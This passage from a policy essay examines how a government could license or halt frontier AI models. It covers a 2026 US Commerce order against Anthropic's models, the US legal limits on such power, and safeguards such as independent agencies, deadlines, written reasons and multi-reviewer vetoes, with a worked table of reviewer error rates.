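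Legion LegalTech, which used the models, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled, The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its lawyers at Spencer Fane. So no court decided whether the order was lawful.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein thinks the government had a plausible legal theory for at least some of what it did. His main objection, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), is that no standard governed the power, and he calls the order "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". Officials had not announced how serious a bypass must be before a model must be withdrawn, and they reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Anthropic warned that treating every company the same way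 would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government can now shut down an American model whenever somebody reports a flaw in it.

#### From access to training

The Commerce order restricted the use of finished models. Anthropic could still train new ones, and no official had to predict what an untrained model would do, so the episode doesn't test whether approval before training works. But it is good evidence of how a government may behave once it has the power to refuse. Within hours, and without a new law, an administration that had just disclaimed mandatory licensing made one company ask permission.

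Legion told the court that losing the models was threatening its survival, and the Washington think tank CEPA argues that the shutdown hurt the people who defend computer networks. A refusal before training would not take away a model people already use, so fewer people would complain if the refusal were a mistake. The company would also have no finished model with which to prove the authority wrong, as Anthropic tried to do in June.

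A training licence would also give the government more leverage. A company that lost one product for 18 days could still sell its older ones, but if it could not train new models, it would eventually have nothing competitive to sell. A president could threaten to refuse a licence unless the company gave the army cheap access or dropped its limits on military use, and could keep those demands out of the licensing decision.

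### Legal limits in the United States

American law would restrain some of this. Mark and Scher examine the likely challenges under free speech, administrative law and the constitutional guarantees of due process and equal protection.

**Speech.** Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. In the closest precedent, a mathematician named Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program that the government treated as a weapon needing an export licence. Courts in the 1990s agreed with him that source code could be speech. An appeals court then withdrew its ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the question is still open.

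Even if training counts as speech, the government could probably license it with the right procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a system for licensing films because it gave cinemas too little protection. The Court required a censor who wanted to ban a film to decide quickly, go to court and carry the burden of proof there. Applied to AI training, those conditions would shift the burden from the developer to the authority and make the approval requirement closer to a power to object.

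A ban on publishing research would be harder to defend in court than a licensing requirement. Mark and Scher expect courts to demand proof of a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The MIRI agreement's restrictions on research into better training methods could face this problem in the United States even if its limits on computation did not.

**Administrative law.** An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic or political importance. According to Rasser, the Supreme Court relied on this doctrine when it struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026. A president who based a national training licence on old export laws would therefore risk losing in court. Congress would also have to let the authority change its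 technical rules quickly, because an ordinary rule can take a year or more to write and then face a lawsuit.

Agencies normally have to explain their decisions, and courts can overturn arbitrary ones. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from these requirements, which is partly why the Commerce Department could act so fast and explain so little. A new law requiring training licences would not have to include that exemption.

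**Equal treatment and fair procedure.** Mark and Scher think restrictions on models are unlikely to violate equal protection. Courts don't give AI companies special protection as a group, so the government would usually need only a rational reason for treating them differently. A company singled out by officials would have a better chance claiming retaliation for its speech, as Anthropic did in the California case. Due process is also a modest obstacle, but Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company whose licence is withdrawn generally has a stronger claim to a hearing than a company that never had one.

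### Who should hold the power, and under what conditions

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers who want AI kill switches have left it "dangerously unclear" who would use one, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The June order gave the power to a single cabinet secretary without specifying when its use would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act would also rely on one secretary.

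A cabinet secretary can act quickly but serves the president. Martijn Rasser, a technology policy specialist at the Special Competitive Studies Project, would give the job to an independent agency whose leaders served fixed, overlapping terms. That would help, although the Supreme Court has increasingly let presidents remove agency heads. Rasser would also make officials wait before taking jobs in the industry, accredit several competing evaluators, and fund the agency with taxes instead of company fees. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year, which is less than 1% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026.

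Critics fear that companies would capture such an agency. Rasser replies that the June order was already a case of capture, because one company's private report to a cabinet member led to another company's shutdown, with no independent check.

#### Deadlines and written reasons

Rasser proposes a 30-day review before a model's release. In an emergency, the agency would have 72 hours to check a specific claim before it could impose a temporary order. It would then have 30 more days to publish a written decision. The order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline, and a court could review the result. The agency could also choose a milder remedy, such as requiring a repair, monitoring the model more closely or limiting it to fewer users. In June, officials could have required Anthropic to build the new filter while Fable stayed available.

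These rules suit checks at release. Under a worldwide block on training, however, a refusal could not lapse when the authority missed a deadline, because the run would then start without approval. Sending late cases to a second panel would fit a block better, and the national bills could also use this option.

A requirement to give written reasons is easier to combine with a block. An official who has to name the evidence and the rule behind a refusal will find it harder to act on a grudge, and later applicants can learn from the reasons what the authority expects. Some evidence will be secret, so Rasser would require an unclassified finding alongside any classified one.

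#### Several key-holders

Requiring several people to agree makes abuse harder, but the voting rule matters a great deal. Suppose each reviewer refuses 10% of safe runs and approves 20% of dangerous ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Who can block a run | Safe runs refused | Dangerous runs approved |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer | 10% | 20% |
| Any one of three reviewers | 27% | 0.8% |
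| Two of three reviewers | 2.8% | 10.4% |

Giving each of three reviewers a veto catches nearly every dangerous run but blocks more than a quarter of the safe ones. A majority vote makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single reviewer would, though it still lets through about a tenth of the dangerous runs. A society would prefer the vetoes if it feared extinction and the majority vote if it expected moderate harm. Real reviewers would read the same forecasts and share many blind spots, so the gains would be smaller than those in the table.

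#### Appeal and expiry

An appeal is useful only if the judges can examine the technical evidence and decide before the project loses its value. A specialised panel with access to the developer's tests could do this faster than an ordinary court. It could also hear appeals against approvals, for example from the authority's own scientists if they think an approved run is dangerous. Drug companies can challenge a refusal, but the people a bad approval would harm seldom have anyone to represent them.

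Rasser would also have the agency's powers expire unless Congress renewed them. An expiry date forces legislators to review the agency's record, and it limits the damage if a temporary emergency power turns out to be a bad idea. But a deadlocked Congress could let a block on dangerous training lapse without deciding that it was safe to do so. Lawmakers could instead set an expiry date only for the power to refuse small runs and keep the power over the largest ones in place.

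Most of these protections depend on national courts, and a worldwide authority might have no court above it. Under the MIRI draft, for example, a company whose project was vetoed by China or the United States would have no neutral body to appeal to. A treaty could at least require each government to give written reasons for a veto and let an independent panel publish an opinion on them. Governments could ignore the opinion, but one that repeatedly vetoed its rival's safe projects would find it harder to claim that it was acting for safety.
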